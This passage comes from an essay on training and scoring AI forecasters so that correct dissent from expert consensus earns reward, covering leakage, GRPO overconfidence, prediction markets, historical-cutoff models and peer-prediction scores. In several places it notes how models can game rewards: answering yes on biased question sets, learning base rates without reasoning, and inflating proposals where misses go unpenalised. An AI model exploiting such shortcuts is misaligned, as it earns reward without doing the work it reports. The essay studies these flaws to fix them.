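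A version trained on one date per event reached 0.668. The advantage of training on several dates was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before an event, but only 0.017 for those made in the last three days. This is encouraging for rewarding correct dissent, because the consensus has the most room to be wrong early on. However, training on more dates does not shorten the wait for an event's outcome.

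### Leaked answers

A model can appear to forecast well because it has already seen the outcome. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang et al., 2026) distinguishes feature leakage, where the material the model reads contains later information, from parametric leakage, where the model learned the outcome in its original training. Both kinds of leakage have occurred. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang et al., 2025) recounts that several reports in 2024 put language models close to the best human forecasters, and that critics then found tests that used events from before the models' knowledge cutoffs and searches that returned articles written after the event.

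Some leaks come from the choice of questions. Suppose a developer collects resolved questions that ask whether something will happen by a date still in the future. The only ones already resolved are those where it happened, so a model can score well by always saying yes. The Polymarket study therefore tested its model only on questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. It also used OpenAI's o3 model to look for headlines containing facts that nobody could have known on the forecast date, and dropped the affected questions.

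### Drift towards 0% and 100%

The Polymarket model became overconfident when trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm. It put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0% or 100%. In one case it wrote that an event's probability was "almost zero" and then answered 0.000. The overconfidence came from a step in which GRPO divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group to keep updates at a steady size. When Turtel and colleagues removed this step, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%.

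With two attempts, one at 5% and one at 30%, the division turns every difference into plus or minus one:

| Reward for the 30% attempt, relative to the group | Without division | With division |
|---|---|---|
| Claim proves true (3 in 10) | +0.206 | +1 |
| Claim proves false (7 in 10) | −0.044 | −1 |
| Average | +0.031 | −0.4 |

Division makes the dissenter's gains and losses the same size, so training favors whichever attempt comes closer more often. The 5% attempt comes closer seven times in ten, so training moves the model away from the correct answer.

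Ye and colleagues derive the general effect for large groups of attempts. Training pulls the model towards a distorted target, in which they divide each outcome's true probability by the spread of scores that the attempts would receive if that outcome occurred, then rescale the results to add up to one. For a yes-or-no claim with true probability *q*, and attempts clustered closely around *p*, the spread is proportional to 1 − *p* if the claim is true and to *p* if it is false. The target *t* then satisfies

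*t* / (1 − *t*) = *q* / (1 − *q*) × *p* / (1 − *p*).

Training therefore pulls a model that correctly estimates 30% towards 16%. Once its estimate is 16%, the target falls to about 7%, and it keeps falling towards zero. If a claim's true probability is above 50%, the estimate drifts towards 100% in the same way. Other parts of the algorithm slow this process, and the distortion can take other forms when there are more than two possible answers.

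In Ye and colleagues' experiments, dividing by the spread steadily worsened both the Brier and the logarithmic score, whichever one they used as the reward. It barely affected how often the answer the model rated most likely was right, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the fault. The fault is particularly bad for disagreements such as 5% versus 30%, because a model could assign a claim a lower probability than the experts do even though its developers had chosen a proper score.

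In the Polymarket study, removing the division caused the model to start mixing Chinese into its English and trailing off in fragments. Turtel and colleagues countered this with an automatic scorer that deducts reward for gibberish and can add some for the quality of the explanation. The bonus for explanation quality is suspect because it adds a small approval reward, based on how convincing the scorer rates the explanation, to the outcome reward.

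### Base rates and noise

A model can earn most of the available reward by learning base rates (how often events of a given kind happen) and ignoring the evidence on each claim. Suppose 5% of the claims that experts reject are true, and careful study could separate the rejected claims into a tenth with a 30% chance of being true and the rest with about a 2% chance. Changing the forecast from 50% to 5% on every claim improves the average Brier score by 0.2025. Using the careful study as well adds only 0.007. About 97% of the improvement therefore comes from learning the base rate.

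Lee and colleagues describe the broader problem as a simple reward structure, meaning that a model can earn rewards for forecasts without reasoning properly. The AlphaBet experiments provide some evidence of this. When Ye and colleagues gave the trained and untrained models the same articles, the trained model's error was about 0.06 lower. When they gave both models only the question, its error was still 0.035 lower, so more than half of the improvement in judgment appeared without any articles. Training also improved the search for evidence, but this reduced the error by only 0.011 to 0.016.

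Base rates sometimes support a correct dissent. Metaculus describes a question on whether Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl. Professional forecasters gave it 78%, partly because he had been at the two previous games, while the bots stayed closer to the status quo at 20%. He did not attend. On youth unemployment in China, the bots were right for the opposite reason, because they allowed for the possibility that a July spike would continue when the professionals expected the usual seasonal fall. Metaculus picked these cases to illustrate disagreements, so they don't show how often the bots are right when the two groups disagree.

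The other difficulty is that one outcome is very weak evidence about a probability. If experts give a claim a 5% chance of being true and the correct probability is 30%, an attempt that repeats the consensus will still score better than one that answers 30% seven times in ten. The algorithm then reinforces every step of that attempt's reasoning, sound or not. Comparing several attempts at the same question does not solve this, because they all share the same outcome. With the Brier score, it takes about 54 independent claims of this kind before the average advantage of answering 30% rather than 5% is two standard errors above zero. AlphaBet's 3,965 forecasts covered only 1,028 outcomes, so they contain less independent evidence than 3,965 forecasts of separate outcomes would.

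This would be manageable if rejected claims came in large batches of similar cases, but Lee and colleagues point out that many important events have few close precedents. They suggest adding auxiliary rewards and subquestions, which would give the model more to learn from than a single yes-or-no outcome.

### How good AI forecasters are now

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from them (p = 0.41), as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets. The institute warned that its human forecasts dated from 2024 and that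 the comparison relied on a statistical extrapolation.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that these superforecasters had worked largely alone and done little updating, whereas they normally discuss and revise their forecasts. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services.

Metaculus's tournaments use fresh human forecasts each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). The professionals' lead was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten.

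Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people. De Neufville (2026) says in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that they are now close. AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August 2026, though Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cautions that luck plays a heavy part in this seasonal contest of about fifty questions. De Neufville thinks the AI systems' main advantage is speed, because they can base nearly every part of a forecast on historical frequencies and detailed research that would take him a week.

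It is unclear how much of this progress comes from training on outcomes. Cassi's system, for example, is a pipeline that searches for news, filters it and combines several models. Matching skilled humans also doesn't show that a system can tell when the crowd is wrong, since a forecaster can score very well by agreeing with an accurate crowd.

### Where the model and the market disagree

The Polymarket study tested its model by simulating trades on 1,265 questions. The model bought one "yes" share when its forecast was above the market price and one "no" share when it was below. A share pays $1 if the chosen answer proves right, and the simulation added a cent to each price for costs. The model spent $433 and made a profit of $52 (12%), compared with $39 for OpenAI's o1.

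The model could make money despite having a larger error than the market because the size of each bet was fixed. The result depended only on whether the model was on the right side of the price, so a forecast that went much too far lost no more money than one that went slightly too far. The totals imply that the model paid an average of 34 cents a share and won about 38% of its bets. On average it bet on answers that the market priced as unlikely, and it lost most of its bets but made money overall, much as a well-calibrated 30% dissenter would.

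The profit came almost entirely from questions where the market price was between 40% and 60%, and the model's bets on these won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. Turtel and colleagues found no significant edge when prices were close to 0% or 100%. Long shots win so rarely that a small edge there would be hard to detect, but the result is still discouraging, because the model showed skill only where there was hardly any consensus to dissent from, and not where the consensus was strong, as it is at a price of 5%.

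A much larger set of forecasts supports the same conclusion. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, gives entrants the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 423,396 of these market forecasts and found that 442 of 527 entrants did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

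The scores compare each forecast with the price on the due date, which reflected ten more days of news than the price in the prompt. Dominus therefore overstates the result by describing the 442 as losing to the price they were shown. A better comparison is with an entrant who submits the price from the prompt. That entrant would score 70.9 on the benchmark's index, where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who always answers 50% scores 50. About three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored 70.9 or lower.

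The institute also ran its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the market price. Without it, their median score was 51.5, barely better than always answering 50%. With it, they scored 68.1, so copying the price would have scored better than adjusting it. The baseline models are weaker than the systems at the top of the leaderboard, but disagreeing with the market has lowered most entrants' scores on balance. Dominus found that forecasters did best relative to the market where its price was least certain. Half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%.

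Staying near the market price is a sensible strategy for a model that is rewarded for accuracy and can see the price. Good Judgment notes that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. It also summarises a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system that by its own account "relied heavily on market-based trackers" matched the market but did not beat it. Superforecasters beat the market in September 2025 by holding their forecast of a rate cut at 100% when prices implied a probability in the low nineties. This was modest dissent, since the market already expected the cut.

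Han and colleagues acknowledge that their models could look up betting odds too, and that nobody has worked out how this affects what such models learn. Hiding the odds during training would force a model to form its own view. Developers could then show it the odds at the end and train it to decide how far to move its view toward them, which would target the skill that correct dissent needs. None of the four studies did this. AlphaBet's training narrowed the gap with the crowd, but the model still did worse than the crowd. Before training, it typically gave the actual outcome about 48% as much probability as the crowd did, and afterwards about 67% as much.

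### Claims missing from the training questions

Training on past events limits how long a question can stay open. The event has to happen after the model's original training data ends and before the developers start work. That window is usually only months long, which is too short for claims that take decades to settle. AlphaBet's forecasts ran from August 2025 to February 2026. The questions in *Future-as-Label* took between a few days and several weeks to resolve, and FutureWorld's took one day.

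The questions are mostly about politics, economics, companies, sport and the weather, and few are about scientific theories. Market consensus also differs from scientific consensus. Polymarket's bettors lose money when they are wrong and can change their minds within minutes, whereas a scientist may lose nothing for rejecting a theory that proves true after she retires. A scientific consensus might therefore be easier to beat than a market, or it might be harder, since experts know their field better than most bettors know the subjects they bet on. These experiments can't show which is true.

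The rules for discarding questions also make correct dissent harder to reward. *Future-as-Label* drops any question that its resolver cannot settle with high confidence, and FutureWorld drops any without an answer on the second evening. Both rules are reasonable ways to keep errors out of the rewards, but a claim that most experts reject and that later turns out to be true is likely to be disputed for years. In the 1930s, for example, either rule would have excluded the question of whether continents drift.

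Cold fusion would have fitted the time limit, but the reward would have depended on how the question was worded. In March 1989, a developer might have asked whether another laboratory would report signs of fusion by June. Several did, so training would have rewarded a model for believing in an effect that later tests failed to find. A more careful developer might have asked whether the US Department of Energy's panel would find the evidence persuasive by the end of the year. It did not, so a sceptical model would have earned the reward. But a model answering that question would have been predicting expert opinion, so the reward would have been an approval reward delayed by eight months.

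## When vindication takes decades: earlier payment and tests on the past

Training on past events works only for questions that resolve within weeks or months, and theories usually take longer. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* (2026), the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, argues that the methods behind AI's success in mathematics and programming may therefore suit science badly. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model earns reward for answers that a program can check. People who expect it to work for science assume that experiments can do the checking. Patel's case against this has three premises:

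1. A decisive test of a theory can take decades or centuries.
2. A better theory may at first predict no better than the one it eventually replaces.
3. A theory that is on the right track may look refuted for a long time.

Stellar parallax shows how long it can take to test a theory. In the third century BC, the Greek astronomer Aristarchus proposed that the Earth moves round the Sun. If it does, nearby stars should seem to shift slightly against distant ones over the year. Nobody could see a shift, and the Athenians dismissed the idea. The stars are so far away that nobody successfully measured the shift until Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel did in 1838, about 2,100 years after Aristarchus.

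Copernicus revived the Sun-centred theory in 1543. Patel points out that it was less accurate than Ptolemy's Earth-centred model, which astronomers had been correcting for over a thousand years. It was also no simpler, because Copernicus rejected one of Ptolemy's mathematical devices and had to add extra circles to the orbits to compensate. A reward for accurate predictions would have gone to Ptolemy. The new theory did explain why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, and it implied that Venus has phases like the Moon's, which Galileo saw in 1610. But Tycho Brahe's rival model, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth, also implied both.

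William Prout proposed in 1815 that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, a theory that later looked refuted. Most weights seemed to fit, but chlorine's was measured at 35.5. Prout's followers blamed impurities, but no chemical reaction could remove them, and more careful measurement gave 35.46. Almost a century passed before scientists realised that chlorine is a mixture of isotopes, atoms that behave alike chemically but differ in weight. Each isotope's weight is very close to a whole number. Anyone who had forecast that better measurements would bring chlorine to a whole number would have lost points every time, even though Prout had noticed something real.

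Patel concludes that developers can't easily reward big conceptual breakthroughs, because people recognise them only decades later, by how productive they turned out to be. He would like to see many AI scientists with different biases, each stubbornly pursuing its own programme. But his examples are among the slowest in the history of science, and most of the famous dissenters described earlier were vindicated after ten to thirty years. Astronomers also accepted that the Earth moves long before Bessel's measurement. Patel grants this, and credits a kind of judgement that nobody understands well enough to write into a reward. But a designer may be able to use the results of that judgement, such as changes in expert opinion, without understanding it.

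### What the delay costs

If a reward loses 5% of its value with each year of delay, after 50 years it keeps 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. When a claim proves true, a 30% forecast earns 1.79 points more than a 5% consensus, but after a 50-year delay those points would be worth only 0.14. A more basic problem is that AI developers replace their models every year or so. The model that earned the reward would have been out of use for decades by the time the reward arrived. Its developers could train a successor on the stored claim, but a single outcome provides very little training signal.

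Discounting can also encourage dishonest forecasts when false claims are settled sooner than true ones. If every claim took 50 years, gains and losses would shrink equally and honest forecasts would still have the best expected score. But bold claims often take longer to confirm than to refute. Most laboratories that tried to reproduce cold fusion had failed within months, whereas continental drift took half a century to win acceptance. Suppose a claim takes five years to resolve if it is false and 50 if it is true. The penalty for being wrong keeps 77% of its value and the reward for being right keeps 8%. By the formula for weighted scores in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, someone who gives the claim a 30% chance of being true would get the best expected score by reporting about 4%, which is below the consensus. The organiser can prevent this by settling all scores on the same date, but then everyone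 has to wait for the slowest claims.

### Bets that a dissenter can sell early

In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) proposed "idea futures", which are betting markets on scientific questions. They would let a dissenter collect part of the reward before anyone settles the claim.

Hanson starts with a bet on the weather. A bank takes $10 and issues two coupons, one worth $10 if it rains on Monday and the other worth $10 if it doesn't. Exactly one will pay, so the bank takes no risk. If people trade the first coupon at $3.20, the market's probability of rain is 32%. Hanson calls these coupons contingent assets and writes them as "X if A", where A is a claim that a judge has agreed to settle and X can be cash, a share or a bond. Using shares helps with questions that take a long time to settle, because the stake can grow during the wait.

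The person who writes the claim arranges for a judging organisation to rule on it on a specified date. The judges can give a partial verdict. If they find a claim 98% valid, its coupons pay 98% of X. Their fee comes out of the value of the coupons, which gives traders a reason to sell before that date.

If a market holds too little money to pay its judges, Hanson would use an audit lottery. Suppose the market holds $10, the fee can be at most 10%, and the judge charges $5. Hanson would bet the whole $10 at fair odds for a one-in-five chance of $50. If the bet wins, every coupon is worth five times as much, and 10% of the total pays the judge. If it loses, the coupons are worthless and nobody needs a verdict. Scoring rules allow similar savings. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that forecasters have reason to be honest about ten studies even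 if researchers may end up repeating only one. Both methods save money on judging but don't deliver verdicts any sooner.

Hanson's main example is continental drift. Wegener could have opened a betting market on his theory, with an official body of geologists to judge it in a century, and offered to bet at 1–4 odds, showing that he gave the theory at least a 20% chance. Ridicule alone would not have lowered the price, so geologists who called drift impossible would have had to bet against him or let the price stand. As the evidence improved, the price would have risen, and Wegener or his children could have sold their bets without waiting for the verdict.

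In the running example, a coupon that pays $1 if the claim is true costs 5 cents. A dissenter who thinks the claim has a 30% chance of being true expects to make 25 cents if she holds the coupon until the claim is settled. If that takes 50 years, her expected return is only about 3.6% a year on top of whatever the underlying asset earns. But if the price reaches 20 cents after ten years, she can sell for four times what she paid, a return of about 15% a year, even though the market price still implies that the claim is probably false.

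Hanson insists that people must lose credit when they are wrong. Otherwise academics could support every unusual claim and collect on the few that succeeded. He also wants the ratio of possible loss to possible gain to depend on how unusual the position is. In a betting market, the price sets this ratio automatically. If a bet that pays $1 when an unusual claim proves true sells for 5 cents, the dissenter risks 5 cents to gain 95, while someone who bets on the consensus risks 95 cents to gain 5. If 5% of such claims are true, neither side makes money on average.

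### Hanson's objections and replies

One objection Hanson considers is that scientific questions take too long to settle for betting to work. He replies that fifty-year-olds buy forty-year bonds because they know they can sell them at any time. He concedes that incentives are weaker in slow markets, since little information arrives in any one year and there is little to gain from having it first. A rich opponent could also hold the price down in the hope that the dissenter will give up and sell at a loss. As a partial remedy, Hanson proposes linking slow questions to quicker ones through conditional bets, so that someone who settles a small question can earn some of the money staked on the large one.

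Judges may be biased, so Hanson would let several organisations offer to judge the same claim. If the claim's price depended on who was judging, everyone could see which judges the traders distrusted. Judges could also be required to bet part of their fee that a later, better-funded panel would uphold their verdict. This all assumes that opinion on most scientific questions eventually converges. Hanson thinks it does, but he suggests checking this against a random sample of controversies from past centuries.

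Traders can profit from publishing their evidence if they place their bets first, though some people worry that they would keep it secret. In one of his imaginary cases, a laboratory spends $300,000 measuring the mass of the neutrino, quietly bets on its result, then publishes the evidence and tries hard to convince everyone. It sells when the price has moved and makes $400,000.

Five years later, critics raised the problem of delay again and doubted that enough people would trade. Hanson (1995), in *Reply to Comments on Could Gambling Save Science?*, answered that a funder could pay for an automated trader that always offers to buy and sell. A dissenter could then profit even if no one else ever traded, and the funder's money would go, as a prize, to whoever brought relevant information first. Someone has to bear the risk of a long wait under any system, and he thought large laboratories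 could do so more easily than individual researchers. He admitted it was an open question whether such markets would be worth their cost.

He also agreed that they would work less smoothly when scientific progress leaves old claims without a clear meaning. Prout's claim is an example. Chlorine's atomic weight is about 35.45, so a judge who took Prout's words literally would still rule against him today.

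### Markets on whether studies replicate

Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science!* describes how Hanson's paper led to a real test. A roommate mentioned the paper to the economist Anna Dreber as she was wondering how good she was at spotting psychology findings that would not hold up. She and her colleagues later ran markets on which studies would replicate in the Reproducibility Project, a large effort to repeat published psychology experiments. The markets did far better than any individual trader, and the researchers suggested that such markets could help choose which studies to repeat when money is short.

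The markets rewarded a useful form of dissent, because traders could earn money by betting against a published result. Dreber and her colleagues also used the prices to estimate how likely the hypotheses had been before anyone tested them, and the median was only 9%. If an experiment detects a real effect 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none, one positive result raises a hypothesis's probability from 9% to about 61%, and a second raises it to about 96%. Doubting a single striking result may therefore be quite reasonable.

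This is good evidence that markets can combine scientists' doubts when an experiment is already planned and everyone knows what will count as success. It is much weaker evidence that they can do so when the bet is on a theory that geologists will judge in a century.

A trader who sells early earns the selling price minus the purchase price, and neither price depends directly on whether the claim is true. If there had been a market on cold fusion in March 1989, someone who thought the claim was nonsense but expected excited reports could have bought at 10 cents, sold at 40 in April and kept the profit when the claim collapsed. Hanson observes that traders profit whenever they can persuade other people to copy their last trade. The prospect of a verdict limits this kind of trading, because whoever holds the coupons at the end takes the loss, but the limit is weak when the verdict is a century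 away. A model rewarded based on changes in expert opinion over a few years would learn partly what is true and partly what experts will soon find persuasive.

### Scoring what a theory predicts soon

A theory that takes decades to establish may still predict something people can check within a few years. Einstein's general relativity of 1915 predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the bending Newton's theory gives, and astronomers confirmed this at the eclipse of 1919. *The Coherence Principle* (2026) calculates that a rule favouring theories that fit the accepted principles of 1900 would have counted strongly against general relativity. A reward for predicting the eclipse result would not have had this bias.

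Suppose experts give a theory a 5% chance of being true and a dissenter gives it 30%. If the theory is true, a certain observation will occur, and if it is false, the observation has only a 5% chance. The experts should then give the observation a probability of about 10%, and the dissenter about 34%. If it occurs, she beats them by 1.23 points on the logarithmic score, and if it doesn't, she loses to them by 0.31. With a 5% yearly discount and a wait of four years, her gain is worth about 1.0, compared with 0.14 for a larger reward that arrives after 50 years. By Bayes's rule, the observation should also raise the experts' probability for the theory from 5% to 51%.

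Many small predictions can build a record quickly. Hanson describes Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist who could not interest meteorologists in his unusual theory of long-term weather cycles. From June 1988 he bet against the bookmaker William Hill, which used odds from the British meteorological service. Over six months he made 25 bets a month and won 80% of them. His record shows that he could beat the odds, but someone with a different theory might have won the same bets, so it does not show that his theory was the reason.

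If two theories make the same prediction, they earn the same score. Scoring the phases of Venus would have separated Copernicus from Ptolemy but not from Brahe. Djajadikerta gives a later example in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*. When Einstein published special relativity in 1905, Hendrik Lorentz already had a theory that explained the known data about as well. Lorentz kept the ether, an invisible medium that was supposed to carry light, and assumed that objects shrink as they move through it. Einstein's theory proved far more fruitful, but the two theories would have scored about the same on the experiments of the time.

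A false theory can also predict well. Djajadikerta describes how the physician William Farr found that deaths in London's 1849 cholera outbreak fell sharply with height above the Thames. Farr thought foul air collected in low places. In fact, the low districts were closer to the contaminated river. His theory would have scored well at forecasting which districts the next outbreak would hit hardest. A dissenter who blamed the water could have beaten him only on a question that distinguished the two causes, such as how many people would die in two districts at the same height with different water supplies. Rewards for near-term predictions therefore work best when the organiser chooses questions on which the rival theories make different predictions.

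Sometimes no such question is available. Continents move by a few centimetres a year, far too little for anyone to measure in the 1920s. Prout's theory did make near-term predictions, and they were wrong.

### Models trained only on old text

Many historical claims have already been settled, so developers could test a model on them without waiting. They could train it only on text written up to 1930, ask it for probabilities on the disputed claims of that time, and score its answers against what scientists have found since.

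Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed the best-known test of this kind. As *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes it, an AI system would receive all knowledge from before 1911 and try to produce general relativity independently. By 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and his idea that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable in a small enough region, so the system would start with much of his groundwork. A cutoff of 1900 would make the test much harder. The rule in *The Coherence Principle* shows how much physics changed after 1900, since it favours general relativity when it uses the accepted principles of 1915.

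The test needs a model trained only on old text, because telling a modern model to forget what came later doesn't reliably remove that knowledge (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026). Several groups have trained such models. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens (word fragments) of English text from before 1931. Michael Hla's GPT-1900 is smaller and stops at 1900. A second version adds text up to 1905 (mhla, *GPT-1905*). It covers Max Planck's early work and Lorentz's electron theory, but not special relativity.

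In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built a third model, TypewriterLM, and compared it with the others. They asked each model about events from 1700 to 2025 and counted the answers that contained correct information not already in the question. They also gave the models school science questions.

| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Correct on events before the cutoff | Correct on events after the cutoff | Correct on science questions |
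|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 13.5% | 0.2% | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 20.3% | 0.6% | 43.3% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 53.3% | 0.9% | 55.8% |

The science questions are multiple choice, and guessing scores about 25%. Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 77.4%. Models that struggle with school science are unlikely to derive general relativity, so their failure is little evidence about how to train a good dissenter. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, mention one attempt at Hassabis's test, the project Machina Mirabilis, but find no case of an AI discovering a new physical principle or mathematical framework. Larger models should do better, although the supply of old text limits their size. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens, enough for a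 model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

Their own experiments with Talkie measured how improbable the model rated nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. It rated events after 1930 as more improbable, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, after which the figure levelled off. This suggests that the training cutoff mostly worked, but doesn't show whether Talkie can tell a good unpopular theory from a bad one. Talkie would suit that test well, because its training text ends in 1930, the year Wegener died, and covers the main debate about continental drift.

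### Leaks and the shortage of revolutions

Questions about events after each cutoff measure leakage, since a correct answer usually means that later text slipped into the training data. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaked answers, on the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to publications that began before 1913 and continued after it. The library catalogue listed only their starting dates. New introductions or footnotes in old books can also add later text.

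Levine and colleagues found that Talkie can reproduce some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Yet The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that, when asked whether a second world war was coming, Talkie answered that this was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". This much leakage of later information makes it hard to treat the answer as a genuine forecast from 1930.

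Measured leakage of less than 1% doesn't show that little leaked, because weak models can't recall most of the events they are supposed to know and so will rarely reproduce the ones that leaked. A single modern physics textbook in the training data could invalidate Hassabis's test. Later knowledge can also enter through modern models used in training. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge Talkie's answers during training and acknowledge that this affected its behaviour. GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers that modern models had written.

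Even a clean and capable model would have few claims to train on because, as Djajadikerta points out, history offers only a limited number of paradigm shifts. A useful test would need dozens of independent claims, including ones that experts were right to reject. If developers rewarded a model for its answers on the famous cases, it would simply learn individual facts, such as that continents move and germs cause disease. They would do better to train it on other claims and keep the famous cases for a final test.

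Recent research provides many more examples. In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected 17,000 cases, each pairing a paper's main insight with the earlier papers it built on. They gave a model the earlier papers and rewarded it for producing something similar to the insight. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) scores research proposals by their similarity to papers from the following year. It notes that this can be unfair to a strong, original proposal that nobody else pursued. Both methods reward a model for anticipating what researchers will publish next, so they are approval rewards with a short delay.

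*Hakken* (2026) tests predictions over a longer period. It has a model propose relations between scientific concepts from the knowledge available at a past date, then checks whether they appear in the literature over the following decade. Proposals that don't appear can't be counted as errors, because someone may still confirm them. A reward based only on successes would break Hanson's rule that people must lose credit when they are wrong, and a model could increase its reward by proposing as many relations as possible.

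Shalyt and colleagues also suggest testing AI systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws. A designer could create thousands of these worlds and would know the right answers immediately. The worlds avoid the leaks and shortage of cases that affect tests on the past, but they contain only the kinds of surprise their designers can think of.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

A more radical approach is to pay forecasters without ever settling the claim. The simplest version rewards people for giving the same answer as someone else. To explain the problem with this, Lehmann describes a game in which players label a picture of an Iberian lynx. If a player recognises the species but doubts that others will, their best answer is "lynx". Everyone ends up guessing the majority's answer, and specialist knowledge earns nothing.

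Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, compares groups instead. An organiser divides forecasters into groups at random and rewards them according to how close their group's median forecast is to another group's. The median of many forecasts is often more accurate than a single forecast, so people have more reason to aim for the truth. In a trial with 1,284 online participants and ten forecasting tasks, reciprocal scoring produced significantly more accurate forecasts than simply asking people what they thought.

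But the trial's participants had to predict what a team of superforecasters would say, and Lehmann suggests they may have expected the team to be much closer to the truth than they were. A dissenter believes the reference group is wrong, so the trial doesn't show that she would report honestly. After reviewing more than 25 ways of rewarding forecasts without checking them, Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend using these methods yet.

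The XPT, a long-range forecasting tournament, asked participants for their own forecasts and for predictions of one another's. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the superforecasters who were best at predicting others put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst put it at 7%. Among subject experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The better predictors may have understood the arguments better. People with typical views may also find it easier to guess what others think. Nobody will know for decades which group was closer to the truth, and until then a reward for predicting others would favour the lower forecasts.

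Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, work out when it is safe to score one forecaster against another. In their market, forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the previous forecasts and then give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. The last few people receive a flat fee. For everyone else the final forecast, *r*, takes the place of the outcome, and someone who moves the market from *c* to *p* earns

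*r* ln(*p*/*c*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *c*)).

This is the logarithmic score against the consensus, with another person's probability in place of "true" or "false". A dissenter who moves the market from 5% to 30% earns 0.11 if the final forecast is 20%, and loses 0.20 if it is 5%. She maximizes her expected score by reporting what she expects the final forecast to be.

How far this pulls the dissenter back to the consensus depends on what the final forecaster knows. Suppose everyone starts with an estimate of 5%, and the dissenter's private evidence raises hers to 30%. The final forecaster doesn't see her report but has some independent test results, each with an 80% chance of being correct.

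| Test results the final forecaster has | Dissenter's best report |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 7% |
| 5 | 21% |
| 10 | 28% |
| 20 | 30% |

If the final forecaster knows nothing new, the dissenter does best to repeat the consensus. If the forecaster has seen twenty results, the final forecast will probably be close to the truth, so the dissenter can report almost exactly what she believes.

In the actual market, the final forecaster does see her report. This removes her incentive to move towards the consensus as long as he believes her, but it gives her an incentive to exaggerate, because she earns more when they agree on a confident forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that both incentives shrink as the final forecaster gains independent evidence, and that honesty is strictly best once he has enough. Their proof assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs, reasons perfectly and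 knows that the others do too. It also assumes that the forecasters' evidence is related only through its connection to the truth.

Geologists in the 1920s did not meet these conditions. Many shared the same doubts about what could drive continents, and the sea-floor data did not yet exist. More geologists would have added forecasts but little independent evidence. If the market had closed at 5% in 1930, Wegener would have lost points for disagreeing.

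Copies of one language model have a similar weakness, because they learned from the same text and tend to make the same mistakes. A later model with access to new experiments would be a better final forecaster. But if its developers had trained it to please experts, today's model would earn its reward by predicting what experts will later approve of.

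## Rewarding answers that are more common than people predict

Another design has each person give an answer and predict how everyone else will answer, then favours whichever answer is more common than people predicted. It needs neither a verdict nor a final forecaster with new evidence, so the reward is ready as soon as everyone has replied.

Suppose a survey asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Of the people surveyed, 65% say yes, but on average they predicted that 75% would. "No" therefore gets 35% of the votes instead of the expected 25%, and it is correct, because the capital is Harrisburg. "No" is more common than predicted because people who think the capital is Philadelphia expect nearly everyone to agree, and people who know it is Harrisburg also know how easy the mistake is, so they too predict a lot of yes votes.

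### The Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec, an economist at MIT, turned this idea into a payment in 2004 and called it the Bayesian truth serum. Someone who gives answer *k* earns

ln(*x*ₖ / *y*ₖ) + Σⱼ *x*ⱼ ln(*p*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ).

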